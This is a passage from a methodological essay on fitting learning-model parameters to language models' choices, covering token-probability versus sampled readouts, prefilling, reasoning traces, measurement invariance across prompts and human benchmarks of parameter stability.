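The last readout is a number the model states, such as the chance from 0 to 100 that Planet X has gold. This can bypass the softmax. If the stated chance rises from 50 to 60 after a find, the learning rate is 0.2, whatever β is. But the numbers a language model states may not be the values that determine its choices.

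Tsvilodub and colleagues compared several readouts on a test of irony, humour and other indirect language, using older language models. No readout was best for all four models. Within OpenAI's text-davinci-002, string scores, letter probabilities and freely written answers each did best in some parts of the test. By contrast, *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports the same pattern of bias towards popular wrong answers whether the researchers scored a single letter or the full answer.

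### Fitting probabilities instead of choices

Token probabilities give the researcher the logit on each trial instead of one choice drawn from it. For a given learning rate, a linear regression of the logits on the value differences then gives the slopes for planned and model-free values without the division by T. The worked choice from the two-step task had a logit of 0.32, and estimating it with a standard error of 0.1 would take about 410 sampled answers.

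A network's logits are fixed for a given prompt, so Buchanan and Foster treat any scatter around the fitted line in a regression on logits as a sign that the choice model is incomplete, not as sampling noise. Scatter unrelated to the values can also make the two readouts give different estimates of β. It doesn't bias the regression slope, but it lowers β in a fit to sampled choices, because the softmax fit attributes the unexplained variation to random choice. By a standard approximation, normally distributed scatter with a standard deviation of 3 logits would roughly halve this β, even with one-token answers at T = 1. The scatter would reduce both slopes by about the same factor, so w would change little.

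Buchanan and Foster derived one estimator for logits and another for sampled choices. They applied the first to open-weight models and the second to closed models, so their estimates of the scale κ may not be fully comparable between the two groups. Return and risk explained 89% to 98% of the variation in the open-weight models' logits. A simple learning model may describe a long bandit history much less well.

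### When the first token is not the answer

Renormalising hides how much probability the valid answers had. If X has 0.006 and Y has 0.004, the renormalised probabilities are again 0.60 and 0.40, so the fit would be the same even though 99% of the probability is on other tokens. In the investment task, the two letters held nearly all the probability in most of the open-weight models, but only 76% in Llama 3.1 70B, even though Buchanan and Foster had started its reply with the words "I choose Option".

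In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured how often the option letter a model is most likely to produce first differs from the answer in the text it then writes. They gave six chat models from Meta and Mistral 414 survey questions about public issues, presenting each question ten times with the options in a different order. The mismatch rate fell from 66.2% for Llama 2 7B to 13.3% for Llama 2 70B. Refusals to answer explained much of the mismatch, but a considerable part remained after excluding them.

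Mismatches were also common on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. The mismatch rates were 51.4%, 35.3% and 13.2% for the three sizes of Llama 2, and between 9.0% and 15.1% for the Mistral models. The smallest Llama 2 model got 41.0% of the questions right when scored on its text answers, but only 34.9% when scored on first-token probabilities.

These models are old, and a bandit task gives a model little reason to refuse. Another result from the survey questions may be more relevant. When the instructions contained a sample question ending in "Answer: C", the first-token readout for Llama 2 70B gave C about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when the instructions said to start with a single letter. With the sample question, the answers in the text were spread more evenly. The history in a bandit task often contains dozens of earlier letters, which could influence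 the first token in the same way. That influence could then appear in the fit as a tendency to repeat choices.

A partial remedy is prefilling, in which the researcher writes the start of the model's reply so that the answer should come next. In *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) used a phrase ending in "my answer is:". They wanted to prevent replies that start with something other than an option, and replies such as "A possible answer could be C", where the first token is a valid letter but not the answer. The table shows their results on MMLU. A first token counts as valid if the most probable token in the whole vocabulary is an option letter. For accuracy, the model's answer is the most probable option letter, even if another token is more probable.

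| Model | Valid first tokens, without and with prefilling | Accuracy, without and with prefilling |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.5%, 99.3% | 63.1%, 68.4% |
| Qwen2 7B | 85.9%, 97.0% | 68.9%, 69.1% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 27.6%, 61.9% | 65.1%, 66.0% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.7%, 41.2% | 76.4%, 79.7% |

Even with prefilling, more than half of Phi-4's first tokens were not valid answers. Without prefilling, Llama's most probable token was a letter only 9.5% of the time, yet the answers read from its letter probabilities were correct 63.1% of the time. A low share of valid tokens is therefore a reason to check the readout, but the renormalised probabilities may still be useful.

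Prefilling also adds text to the context, so it can change the model's choice as well as the format of its answer. In a test of moral decisions, Gemma 7B's accuracy fell from 77.5% to 64.3% with prefilling. Using prefilling in only one of two conditions would add another difference between them.

### One set of facts with three readouts

A brief search found no study that refitted w or β to the same language model under two readouts. The closest comparison is *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models*, in which Kraisingkorn, Pachtrachai and Modecrua (2026) asked language models to predict shoppers' real decisions, such as whether to redeem a coupon. The persona, purchase history and facts about the offer stayed the same, and only the way of getting the answer changed.

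For the scored readout, the researchers told the model to answer YES or NO and recorded the renormalised probability that its first token would be YES. For the generated readout, the model first wrote two to four sentences of first-person reasoning. The researchers then added the same YES-or-NO cue and read the probability in the same way, without sampling a verdict. In a third version, the model stated a likelihood from 0 to 100 before giving any verdict.

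The models tested were the open-weight Qwen3.5-27B and four versions of it trained further on consumer data. The first was trained on examples of many kinds of customer decision, the second on invented personas, the third on examples with written rationales, and the fourth on the same kind of US grocery campaigns that it would later predict. The test data were 2,000 coupon offers at a grocery chain in Southeast Asia, 3,120 online vouchers, 380 cases in which a shop stopped selling a product, and 2,318 campaign offers to US households.

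The main measure was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen shopper who acted gets a higher score than one who didn't. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Each cell shows the AUC for the scored readout, then for the generated one.

| Version of Qwen3.5-27B | Coupons | Vouchers | US campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.591, 0.613 | 0.637, 0.612 | 0.786, 0.747 |
| Many kinds of decision | 0.697, 0.682 | 0.664, 0.580 | not reported |
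| Personas | 0.626, 0.531 | 0.664, 0.519 | not reported |
| Rationales | 0.721, 0.584 | 0.683, 0.558 | 0.790, 0.698 |
| US campaigns | not reported | not reported | 0.808, 0.778 |

Kraisingkorn and colleagues report that the scored readout did better in 12 of 13 comparisons (p ≈ 0.003). Their test treats the comparisons as independent, although many involve the same shoppers and nearly all involve versions of one network. One of the two comparisons not in the table comes from the product removals, where the generated readout put all 380 cases in the same category. The same network reached an AUC of 0.766 with the scored readout.

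The other comparison used GPT-5.5, without access to token probabilities or control over temperature. The researchers could only compare a number stated before the explanation (AUC 0.824) with one stated after it (AUC 0.810). Researchers can't obtain a scored readout from such a system or test whether β changes with temperature as expected.

The content of the model's reasoning mattered more than having a space for it. On the vouchers, adding an empty or neutral reasoning block barely changed the AUC (0.745 and 0.744, against 0.748 without one).

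The rationales also changed how much the predictions depended on different facts. For coupons, the best single predictor was how often the shopper had redeemed offers before. In the version trained on rationales, the correlation between this rate and the model's predictions fell from 0.72 with the scored readout to 0.31 when the model wrote a rationale first. Only 17% of the rationales explicitly mentioned the rate. If reasoning changed the influence of planned and model-free values in a similar way, the choice of readout would affect w as well as β.

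AUC can't show whether β changed, because multiplying every logit by ten leaves the ranking the same. The probabilities themselves are more informative. These are the results on the coupons for the version trained on many kinds of decision:

| Readout | AUC | Average probability of redeeming | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored | 0.697 | 0.759 | 0.469 |
| Generated | 0.682 | 0.213 | 0.219 |
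| Stated number | 0.689 | 0.222 | 0.149 |

The shoppers actually redeemed 19.9% of the coupons. The three readouts ranked the shoppers about equally well, but the scored probabilities were far too high on average. A choice model fitted to the scored probabilities would need a strong bias towards YES, while one fitted to the generated readout would need a bias towards NO. In the version trained on rationales, 87% of the probabilities after a rationale were below 0.02 or above 0.98, while the scored probabilities were smoothly distributed.

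Kraisingkorn and colleagues recommend ranking customers by the scored readout and having the model write its explanation afterwards, so that it can't affect the score. They suggest estimating rates from the numbers the model states when the scored probabilities are poorly calibrated. But in the version trained on US campaigns, the scored probabilities were already well calibrated, and asking for a number reduced the AUC by 4.6 points.

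Their recommendation depends on having real purchases to predict, so that the readouts can be compared for accuracy. A researcher measuring how much a language model itself plans has no such outcome to check against, and so can't assume that either readout is correct when two give different values of w.

### Two values of β from the same reasoning

Suppose a language model reasons before choosing between A and B, and A's value is higher by 0.2. In 70% of its reasoning traces, the text leads to A, and the final token is A with a probability of 0.99. In the other 30%, the text leads to B, and A has a probability of only 0.01. The overall probability of choosing A is

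0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.696, or about 0.70

The logit of this probability is 0.83, but the final token in each trace has a logit of 4.6 or −4.6. Dividing by the value difference gives β:

| What the researcher uses | Logit for A | β |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sampled answers, over many traces | 0.83 | 4.1 |
| Average logit, over many traces | 1.84 | 9.2 |
| Final token of one trace that leads to A | 4.60 | 23 |

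A trace that leads to B would even give a negative β. Only the value of 4.1 is comparable to a β fitted to a person's choices. The value of 23 mostly reflects how strongly the written reasoning determines the last token. Averaging the traces' probabilities instead of their logits gives 4.1 again, so the choice of which to average matters for reasoning models.

The example also shows why temperature has less effect at the end of a trace. If the reasoning texts stay the same and only the final token is sampled at T = 2, the overall probability of A falls from 0.70 to 0.66, and the fitted β falls from 4.1 to 3.4 rather than halving.

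Traces don't always split this way. In Foster's matching game with the two larger prizes, Gemma 4 31B reasoned through 72 versions of the prompt as the player who wins by matching. In 65 of those versions, it chose the option with the large prize in all 40 replies. Sampled answers and final-token probabilities would both look almost deterministic in these cases.

Results pooled over prompts can hide this consistency. When the prizes gave the player no reason to favour either option, Gemma chose the first-listed one in all 1,440 replies. Foster had balanced the order of the options, so in the pooled results Gemma chose each option half the time.

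A model may give a near-certain answer after reasoning even when its preference is weak. When Foster told Qwen3.8 27B to choose letters with stated probabilities, its choices after reasoning missed the targets by an average of 18.4 percentage points. With access to a random-number generator, the average error fell to 1.4 points. A high β after reasoning may therefore partly reflect that the model has no way to choose at random.

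### Predicting the next choice and playing a whole run

Token probabilities also depend on whose choices are in the history. A researcher can give a language model another player's history and read the probability of that player's next choice (prediction), or let the model play the whole run with its own choices (generation). *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in Centaur, a Llama model further trained on data from human experiments.

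One of their tasks was a bandit with a reversal. Machine 1 paid on 80% of trials and machine 2 on 20%, and these rates swapped without notice after 50 of the 100 trials. The researchers tested prediction on 32 runs of a simulated learner with α = 0.5 and β = 2.5, and tested generation by letting each language model play 32 runs at a sampling temperature of 1.

Centaur predicted the simulated learner's choices better than the original Llama 3.1 70B did. But when the models made their own choices, Llama's looked more like the learner's, while Centaur adapted only weakly to the reversal. In some runs, Centaur stayed with machine 1 after the first few trials, even when that machine no longer paid well. In others, it switched between the machines almost at random.

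A rule can predict a player's choices well and still play poorly. Suppose a player repeats the previous choice on 80% of trials. A rule that always gives the last choice a probability of 0.8 has an average negative log-likelihood of 0.50 per trial, compared with 0.69 for guessing. It also predicts well after the reversal, because the history includes the player's switch to the new choice. When the rule generates the choices, the history contains only its own choices, which don't depend on the rewards, so it can't learn which option is better.

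Part of Centaur's advantage in prediction could come from how the probabilities were calculated. Namazova and colleagues calculated the language models' probabilities over the whole vocabulary, so any probability on invalid tokens made the score worse. If 20% of the probability were on such tokens, the negative log-likelihood would rise by 0.22 per trial, more than the difference between guessing and the repetition rule. Centaur had learned the answer format from similar transcripts, so it may have lost less than Llama. Renormalising the probabilities over the valid answers would show how much of the difference was due to format.

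The horizon task gave a similar result. In this bandit task, people explore more when they have six free choices left than when they have one. Centaur predicted people's choices about as well as a standard learning model, but it didn't show this effect when it played the task itself. In card sorting, which was not part of its training, Centaur did worse than a specialised model at both predicting people's choices and generating its own.

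The choice history therefore affects the fit even when the readout stays the same. Probabilities that closely match the simulated learner's choices would give estimates near α = 0.5 and β = 2.5, the values used to generate that history. A fit to Centaur's own runs would describe different behaviour, since Centaur sometimes never leaves machine 1. To measure how a language model itself learns, a researcher can let it play its own run and record the token probabilities before each choice. This removes the sampling noise from each trial's data and keeps the history based on the model's own choices.

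## Testing whether the indices are invariant across prompts

A researcher who compares w or α between two prompts assumes measurement invariance, meaning that the number measures the same thing under both. Let X be a score, ξ the trait behind it, and g the group or testing condition. *Position* uses the definition that Meredith gave in 1993:

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

F is the distribution of scores, which depends on the trait but not on the group. The test can be invariant even if groups differ in the trait itself. For example, a more extraverted group will have higher scores.

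### Configural, metric and scalar invariance

Researchers usually test invariance with a linear model of each questionnaire item:

score = intercept + loading × trait + noise

The loading is how much the score rises when the trait rises by one unit, and the intercept is the expected score when the trait is zero. Configural invariance requires only that the same items measure the same traits in each group. Metric invariance also requires equal loadings, and scalar invariance requires equal intercepts as well. Meredith's stricter definition also requires the noise to match. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) requires scalar invariance, or its equivalent for ordered answer scales, before anyone compares the average scores of people and language models.

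In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) found that three language models tended to agree with opposite statements, such as being introverted and being extraverted. This tendency would make intercepts unequal, because it changes the score on an item whatever the respondent's level of the trait. The study compared the models with about a million people on a 50-item personality questionnaire. After the opposite items were reverse-scored, people averaged about the same on both kinds of item, but the models scored 0.6 to 1.5 points higher on the items worded in the direction of the trait. The smallest gap, for GPT-4, was not statistically significant.

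Psychometricians developed these levels for questionnaires, so applying them to choice models is an analogy. The fitted parameter takes the place of the score, and the trait is what the chooser actually does, such as how much it relies on planning.

| Level | Questionnaire | Choice model |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | The same items measure the same traits | The same learning model fits best and reproduces the choices |
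| Metric | Equal loadings | A given change in the trait changes the fitted parameter by the same amount |
| Scalar | Equal intercepts as well | A given level of the trait gives the same fitted parameter on average |

Researchers call both the score and the trait w, so the two are easy to confuse. In the hybrid model's equations, w has the same effect on choices under every prompt, but this guarantees invariance only if the model is correct.

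Changing the prompt can break invariance at the configural, metric or scalar level. Configural invariance failed in the inspection game, where the model that best fit DeepSeek's choices changed when the prompt asked for a prediction first. The reward × transition coefficient depends on β as well as w, so a prompt that doubles β roughly doubles the effect of a given difference in w on the coefficient. The coefficient then lacks metric invariance as an index of planning. Scalar invariance fails when a preference for the name "Phenomenal" produces a repetition term of 1.2 in a chooser with no tendency to repeat its choices.

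The level matters for which comparisons are safe. Suppose two language models rely on planning with true weights of 0.3 and 0.5, and three prompts distort the fitted w in different ways:

| Prompt | Fitted w, first language model | Fitted w, second language model |
|---|---|---|
| No distortion | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Adds 0.15 (metric holds, scalar fails) | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Halves w and adds 0.10 (metric fails) | 0.25 | 0.35 |

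With the second prompt, a researcher can still compare the two language models, because the gap of 0.20 between them is correct. Comparing either model with its result under the first prompt would suggest a change in planning that never happened. With the third prompt, even the gap between the models is wrong.

### A change in learning or a change in the measure

Suppose the fitted w of one language model rises from 0.40 to 0.60 when the researcher rewords the instructions. The language model may be planning more, or the new wording may have shifted the estimate without any change in planning. In the linear model, if the loading stays the same, the rise of 0.20 equals the change in the intercept plus the loading times the change in the trait. Any two values of these terms that add up to 0.20 fit equally well. More runs would make the estimate of the rise more precise but wouldn't help determine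 how much of it comes from each term.

Feher da Silva and Hare disagree with Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues on the same question, whether explaining the two-step task removes a distortion or changes people's strategy. People can't forget an explanation, but a researcher can give a language model the same history with and without it, in either order. *Position* likewise counts the ability to intervene directly on the same model as an advantage over research with people. Testing one model both ways removes practice effects and differences between participants, but the researcher still has to interpret a single number.

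Separating the two explanations requires several indicators of the same trait. For planning, these could be the fitted w in the two-step task, how much a language model carries over from one pair of rockets to the other in the revised task by Kool and colleagues, and how far it changes its first choice when the prompt announces that the transitions have reversed. If these indicators have loadings of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, a one-unit rise in planning should raise them by those amounts. If the fitted w rises by 0.2 and the other two don't move, the new wording has probably affected the estimate of w and not planning in general.

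With only two indicators, a disagreement doesn't show which one has shifted. Three indicators that rise together are better evidence, but an instruction that made every choice more consistent could also raise all three if they all depend on β. The indicators should therefore have different weaknesses. One could be a direct question about which planet a ship will probably reach, since the answer doesn't depend on how consistently the language model follows its values.

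### Reliability or invariance

Researchers disagree about whether invariance is the right term for differences between prompts. Lin's workflow reserves the term for comparisons of groups, such as people and language models or two language models, and treats comparisons of prompt variants as a matter of reliability. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, defines the relevant kind, parallel-forms reliability, as the consistency of scores across prompts that mean the same thing and should measure the same construct. *Position* applies invariance mainly to people and language models, but argues that it can't be taken for granted between language models either, because developers train them on different data.

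According to a note to one of the tables in Lin's workflow, however, researchers who compare scores from "systematically varied prompt populations" may need to establish invariance before they interpret a difference in scores as a difference in the construct. The right term therefore depends on what the researcher wants to conclude. If two prompts are paraphrases and the researcher wants one value of w for the language model, a difference between them is measurement error. If the prompts differ on purpose and the researcher interprets the result as a change in a trait, they are conditions to compare, and the comparison requires invariance. The outcome comparisons that doubled ω are conditions of this kind, as are personas and the instruction to take a step back.

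The choice of term can affect which statistic a researcher uses. Suppose five language models have w values of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 with one prompt, and each value is 0.2 higher with another. The correlation between the prompts is 1, so a researcher who measured reliability by correlation would find no problem. An intraclass correlation for absolute agreement, which a shift in the average also lowers, would be 0.56. But neither figure shows whether the shift came from the language models or from the measure.

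Lin's workflow also has a category called "parameter and version stability", which covers decoding settings (temperature and top-p) and updates to the language model. This category has no parallel in classical psychometrics. The checks are still needed at a temperature of 0, because small numerical differences or an unannounced update can change the output for the same prompt. A researcher who uses only that setting also learns nothing about the others.

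### What counts as a participant

Factor analysis needs participants who differ, and it is unclear what a participant is when all the data come from one network. Sühr and colleagues describe two views. In one, GPT-4 is a single individual whose answers vary a little. In the other, each prompt defines a population, and each answer comes from a new individual drawn from it. *Position* lists the choice between them as an open problem.

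When Sühr and colleagues gave the language models a 60-item questionnaire without any persona, the answers varied too little for a factor analysis, even at higher temperatures. They therefore had to create the variation, either by adding personas or by fixing the first answer and asking the other 59 questions in the same conversation. They collected 100 questionnaires in each setting, and none of the three models reproduced the five separate traits found in people. Any structure in such data partly reflects the personas or first answers that the experimenters chose. Similarly, the spread in risk preference among Llama's foraging agents came mostly from three short texts.

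When each "participant" is the same network run with a different random seed, the population is the set of runs that network could produce with that prompt and those settings. Two hundred runs can estimate the population's average w precisely, but they provide no information about other networks or other wordings. In a study that varies the prompt within one language model, Lin treats the prompt condition as the independent unit, so a comparison of two prompts has two units however many runs it includes. *From Prompts to Constructs* gives the example of a researcher who analyses 1,000 outputs at a temperature of 1 as if they came from 1,000 people and gets confidence intervals that are far too narrow.

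The size of the error depends on how much the wording affects w. Suppose w has a standard deviation of 0.15 between runs with the same prompt, and the average w has a standard deviation of 0.08 between equivalent wordings. The squared standard error of the difference between two conditions is then 2 × (0.08²/wordings + 0.15²/runs), where "wordings" and "runs" are the total number of each per condition.

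| Wordings and runs per condition | Standard error from runs alone | Standard error including wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1 wording, 200 runs | 0.015 | 0.114 |
| 1 wording, 2,000 runs | 0.005 | 0.113 |
| 5 wordings, 40 runs each | 0.015 | 0.053 |

Running a single wording ten times as often hardly reduces the real uncertainty, but dividing the original 200 runs among five wordings cuts it by more than half.

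### A design that separates the target from the wording

In their questionnaire study, Schwager and colleagues combined five personas with five versions each of the persona's wording, the task instruction, the question and the answer symbols. This gave 5⁵ = 3,125 prompts for every question and language model. Only the choice of persona should affect the answer, so they treated its effect as the target and the effects of the other four components as artefacts.

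For each prompt, they read the probabilities of the five answers, then used the Wasserstein distance to measure how far these probabilities differed between prompts. This distance is the smallest total movement of probability that turns one distribution into the other. Moving all the probability from answer 3 to answer 4 gives a distance of 1, moving half of it gives 0.5, and moving all of it from 1 to 5 gives 4. On the Big Five Inventory, the distributions from two supposedly equivalent prompts differed by an average of 0.50 to 1.05 steps, depending on the model.

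They then divided the variation among the components. The total variation is the sum of the squared distances between all pairs of prompts, divided by the number of prompts. For each component, they calculated how much variation remained among prompts that shared the same version of it:

share explained = (total variation − variation within versions) / total variation

The artefact share is the variation explained by the four artefact components divided by the variation explained by all five components, including the personas. If the personas explained 20% of the total variation and the four artefact components explained 15%, 10%, 3% and 2%, the artefact share would be 30/50 = 60%. The remaining 50% of the total variation would come from combinations of components, which the method doesn't analyse. Schwager and colleagues report that this unexplained variation was large.

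The Short Dark Triad is a questionnaire about narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. For most of the 13 language models, its median artefact share was between 80% and 100%. On the Big Five Inventory, the personas had a stronger effect in larger models, but some questions had an artefact share above 50% even at 14 billion parameters.

The artefact share combines four components and the persona share only one, so the artefact share would be 80% if all five explained equal amounts. At 50%, the personas still explain four times as much as the average artefact component. The Short Dark Triad result is therefore much worse than it looks when compared with 50%, because above 80% the choice of persona matters less than the average artefact component.

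The artefact share also depends on the personas. One of them is a 28-year-old who enjoys street photography and yoga and sometimes puts off reviewing her finances. This description gives few clues about whether she is talkative, one of the traits in the questionnaire. More specific personas would probably have lowered the share. The paraphrases also aren't always equivalent. One version of this persona turns the delayed reviews into "financial struggles". But rewording the persona had some of the smallest effects in most cases, so this can't explain the overall result.

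For a learning task, the target should be a task feature that ought to change the fitted parameter. To test the learning rate, α, a researcher could use bandits whose payoffs change at five different speeds, because faster changes call for faster learning. The researcher could then use the artefact share to check whether rewording the instructions changes α more than changing the task does. The other components could be the instructions, the cover story, the layout of the history and the option names, which would have to be uninformative. Temperature and readout could be added if resources allow. The researcher would also have to decide in advance whether outcome comparisons count as an equivalent layout.

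Bandit choices are harder to compare across wordings than questionnaire answers, which can each come from a single prompt. Each bandit choice depends on earlier choices, and these may also differ between wordings. One solution is to insert the same recorded histories into every version of the prompt and read the probability of the next choice. With two options, the Wasserstein distance is then the difference between the probabilities of choosing one of them. For example, it is 0.12 if option A has a probability of 0.58 with one wording and 0.70 with another. But Centaur predicted choices well in the reversal task and still played it poorly, so researchers should also let the language model play its own runs with each wording, using the same prearranged payoffs, and compare the fitted parameters.

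The full design would require 18.75 million choices, with 30 runs of 200 trials for each of 3,125 prompts. A balanced subset of 125 prompts would require 750,000 and could still separate the effect of each component from the joint effects of any two. It could not fully separate those joint effects from one another, which may matter given how much variation Schwager and colleagues left unexplained.

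### How stable the parameters are in people

Schwager and colleagues didn't test people, so their results don't show how much instability would be normal in a human sample. *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context* (Eckstein, Master and colleagues, 2022) provides a human benchmark for learning parameters. In that study, 291 people aged 8 to 30 did three learning tasks in one session. The table shows their average learning rate after good outcomes.

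| Task | Average learning rate |
|---|---|
| Buttons: learn which of three buttons goes with each picture, with accurate feedback | 0.07 |
| Butterflies: learn which of two flowers each butterfly prefers, with feedback that is sometimes misleading | 0.22 |
| Boxes: find coins in one of two boxes, where the correct box sometimes switches | 0.77 |

The same people had an average learning rate eleven times higher in one task than in another. Every parameter varied more between tasks than between people within a task. Much of this variation between tasks is probably sensible adaptation, since a switching box requires quick learning. The best-fitting learning model also differed between the tasks, so by analogy with questionnaires, the comparison already fails at the configural level.

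A parameter could still be a stable trait if people who learn quickly in one task also learn quickly in another. Eckstein and colleagues tested this by predicting each parameter in one task from the same parameter in another, adjusting for age.

| Pair of tasks | Coefficient for the learning rate after good outcomes | Coefficient for decision noise |
|---|---|---|
| Butterflies and boxes | 0.13 | 0.28 |
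| Butterflies and buttons | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Boxes and buttons | −0.07 (not significant) | 0.04 (not significant) |

Learning rates after bad outcomes in the box and button tasks had a slightly negative relationship (−0.12, p = 0.058). To check whether noisy estimates could explain these weak relationships, Eckstein and colleagues simulated agents that had identical parameters in all three tasks and fitted their choices in the same way. In every case, the agents' fitted parameters in one task predicted those in another. Most of the correlations were significantly lower in people than in the agents, so noisy estimates alone don't explain the weak relationships.

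Pike, Board and colleagues (2026), in *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters*, tested 548 people on five tasks, and 115 of them repeated the tasks two weeks later. Recovery was excellent for most parameters. Average reliability between sessions was 0.426 when the researchers fitted each session separately and 0.635 when they fitted both together and estimated the correlation within the model. The strongest correlation between inverse temperatures from different tasks had a magnitude of 0.227, or 0.345 in a joint fit. Learning rates showed no reliable correlation between tasks, but only two tasks had a learning rate, and the estimates from one of them were unreliable. A factor analysis produced no learning-rate factor, and a model that grouped the parameters by task fitted the retest data at least as well as one that grouped them by type.

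Part of the weakness comes from measurement error. Lin explains that a measure can't correlate with anything more strongly than the square root of its reliability, so a reliability of 0.426 limits the correlation to 0.65. But Pike and colleagues used joint fits that allow for this error and still found only a moderate link. Good recovery and fair reliability over time therefore don't guarantee that a parameter measures the same trait in a different task.

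A language model whose α changes between tasks is thus not unusual by human standards. A change between paraphrases of one task would be more troubling, because the payoffs and the best strategy stay the same. The two human studies show how much parameters vary when the task changes or when people repeat it, but neither study reworded a task. The effect of rewording would probably fall between those two.

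### Testing w with a joint fit

A joint fit is a simple way to test whether two prompts give the same w. Suppose a researcher has 20 runs of 30 trials with each prompt, or 1,200 first-stage choices in total. The researcher fits the hybrid model to all of them twice, first with one w shared by both prompts and then with a separate w for each. All the other parameters can differ between prompts in both fits, because otherwise a change in β, for example, could distort the estimate of w.

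| Fit | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| Shared w | −612.0 |
| Separate w for each prompt | −605.5 |

The likelihood ratio statistic is twice the difference:

2 × (−605.5 + 612.0) = 13.0

The second fit has one more parameter, so the test has one degree of freedom. If w were the same across the prompts, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time, and a value of 13.0 has a p-value of about 0.0003. The researcher would normally conclude that w differs between the prompts.

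That conclusion is about the fitted value, not invariance. A psychometric test of invariance holds the loadings and intercepts equal across groups but lets the trait differ. This test holds the parameter itself equal, so a significant result could reflect either more planning or a distorted estimate. The researcher should also simulate choices from the fitted hybrid model to check that it reproduces the behaviour with both prompts, and add a second indicator of planning.

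A non-significant result can be misleading too. If the estimate of β is at an imposed limit with both prompts, as it usually was in the two-planet task, sharing β between them does not worsen the fit even when the true values differ. The same method can also detect whether a persona changes parameters it should not affect. If a persona should affect only attitudes to risk, giving each persona its own learning rate should hardly improve the fit.

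The p-value of 0.0003 is also too small, because the test treats the 1,200 choices as independent once the learning model has taken the history into account. A run may favour one ship throughout because of its name or position, so all 30 of its choices share the same error. A rough correction divides the statistic by 1 + (30 − 1) × r, where r is the correlation between errors within a run. With r = 0.10, the statistic falls from 13.0 to 3.3 and the p-value rises to about 0.07. The problem can be worse at a temperature of 0, because two runs with the same payoffs and option names may be identical. Duplicating every run would double the statistic to 26 without adding any information.

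Resampling whole runs, which Lin suggests as a robustness check, accounts for errors shared by the choices within a run. It doesn't account for the wording shared by all 20 runs with the same prompt. If the two wordings lead to even slightly different values of w, the statistic will keep growing as the researcher adds runs. With ten times as many runs, it would rise to about 130, even if two paraphrases of the same prompt would have differed just as much.

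A better test uses several wordings for each condition and treats each wording as one observation. With four per condition, there are 70 ways to divide the eight wordings into two groups of four. The researcher calculates the absolute difference in average w for every division and counts how many of these differences are at least as large as the real one. If only the real division and the same division with its groups swapped give a difference that large, the p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03. With three wordings per condition, there are only 20 divisions, and the p-value can't fall below 0.10 however many runs the researcher adds.
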